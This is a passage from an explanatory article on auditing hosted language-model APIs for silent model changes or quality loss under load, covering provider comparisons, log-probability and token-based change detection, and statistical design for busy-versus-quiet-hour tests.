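Providers have a motive to sell a cheap model's answers as an expensive model's regardless of load, so these results are weak evidence about load shedding. Zhang and colleagues also note that their measurements covered too short a period to show whether a service changed models over time.

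### The same open model at different hosts

Honest hosts can also differ because of their software. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It ran a set of competition maths problems 32 times at each host, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced the scores:

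| Host | First test | After fixes, 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |

Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Azure's score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft updated the software. An auditor who saw only the lower score might have suspected quantisation. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its result.

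Azure's weights could have been identical to OpenAI's, so checking the weights alone would have missed the fault. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort without a reference model. OpenAI now offers hosts a compatibility test for gpt-oss, and Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier checks whether other hosts of its open model Kimi K2 handle tool calls as reliably as Moonshot does.

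Hosts of the same model can also differ in the service they provide. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to Chinese hosts of open models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the official ones, but speed and maximum prompt length differed widely. At some hosts less than 0.3% of responses were slow, while at others nearly 5% were. Several models also responded faster at the end of the period than just after their launch, so a comparison of hosts can soon become outdated.

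The data came from AI Ping, a service that chooses between hosts for its customers. The study's authors work there and disclose this as a possible conflict of interest. They did not compare the quality of the answers, so the differences in service they found are not evidence of degradation.

### Audits by the day and by the hour

Monitoring an endpoint over time is cheap if the auditor needs only one token per request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens). About 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter return log-probabilities.

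The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

Although the samples were hourly, the analysis would miss a daily pattern. It compares the average of 24 consecutive samples with the average of the next 24, so each average covers a full day. If a host used a cheaper model every afternoon, that would affect both averages about equally. Sorting the existing measurements by hour of day might reveal such a pattern.

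*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need log-probabilities. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model makes it output the same one every time. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The team sampled 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together's public changelog confirms one of these changes, the replacement of an old Mistral model with a newer one.

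Most tests of answer quality have also been run daily. In *GardenBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and lower on 23 and 26 August. Two models of similar ability can swap ranks by chance, so this doesn't show that either model changed. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to the log-probability study.

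*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) comes closest to testing whether output quality changes with load. It had a fixed version of GPT-4o solve the same physics task around the clock. The average score was 0.632, and the pattern over the day seemed to differ between weekdays. Each point in the series averages ten answers and, given the reported standard deviation of 0.260, has a standard error of 0.08, so neighbouring points would often differ by 0.1 even if the model didn't change. Testing one task on one model also can't show whether load causes the pattern.

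*Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated a task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because the servers were less busy, but the average quality was fairly stable. This is only weak evidence against a large loss of quality on weekdays, because the test was short and designed to check reproducibility.

### Designing a test for busy hours

A better test would send the same prompts to an endpoint at busy and quiet times and compare both sets of answers with a fixed reference. For an open model, the reference would be a set of answers generated once from the published weights. Possible results include:

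| Quiet hours | Busy hours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | Same as reference | No change large enough to detect |
| Different | Different by the same amount | Static degradation or another permanent difference |
| Same as reference | Different | A change that follows load or time of day |

The auditor should choose the test hours in advance. Identifying busy periods afterwards from slow responses would be unreliable, because a provider that sheds load successfully may answer quickly even at its peak. In the AI Ping data, requests peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. Beijing time and were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m., but a host with customers elsewhere will have different peaks. Repeating the test at the same hours on weekends would help separate the effect of load from that of time of day.

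Larger batches at busy hours can slightly change the answers even at full precision, so the auditor should run the reference weights with small and large batches and measure how much the answers differ. Only a difference larger than this at busy hours would point to degradation. Methods that rely on tokens with nearly equal probabilities are especially likely to mistake the effect of batch size for a different model.

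The answers need to be long enough to reveal the change. One-token tests would miss a provider that ends answers earlier at busy times, as the log-probability study acknowledges. They also can't show whether the answers are worse. To measure quality, the auditor needs tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test.

Running the same tasks at busy and quiet hours reduces the number of tasks needed, because tasks that are too hard at any hour no longer obscure the difference. Suppose 8% of tasks fail at both times, 5% only at busy hours and 2% only at quiet hours, so the failure rates are 13% and 10%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 610 tasks, each run at both times, compared with 1,770 separate tasks in each period without pairing.

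Repeated testing creates false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 endpoints every day for 30 days makes 600 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about 30 would look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by 600, so that only p-values below 1 in 12,000 count as significant. A permutation test with 1,000 random splits can't produce a p-value that small.

The auditor would do better to make one comparison per endpoint at the end of the 30 days, which lowers the number of tests to 20 and raises the threshold to 0.0025. Answers from the same afternoon depend on the same server conditions, so the auditor should treat each day as one unit. The permutation test would then swap the labels "busy" and "quiet" for whole days. Ten days allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is below the threshold. Four days would be too few, because with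 only 16 combinations the p-value cannot fall below about 0.06.

Regular audits are fairly inexpensive. Gao and colleagues paid at most $0.14 per audit with Wikipedia prompts. At that price, two audits a day for 30 days would cost $8.40 per endpoint. Graded tasks and long answers would cost more.

An auditor of a closed model has no weights to check against and can only compare output quality at busy and quiet hours. A repeatable drop at busy hours would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or time of day. The comparison would not detect a model that is quantised all day.
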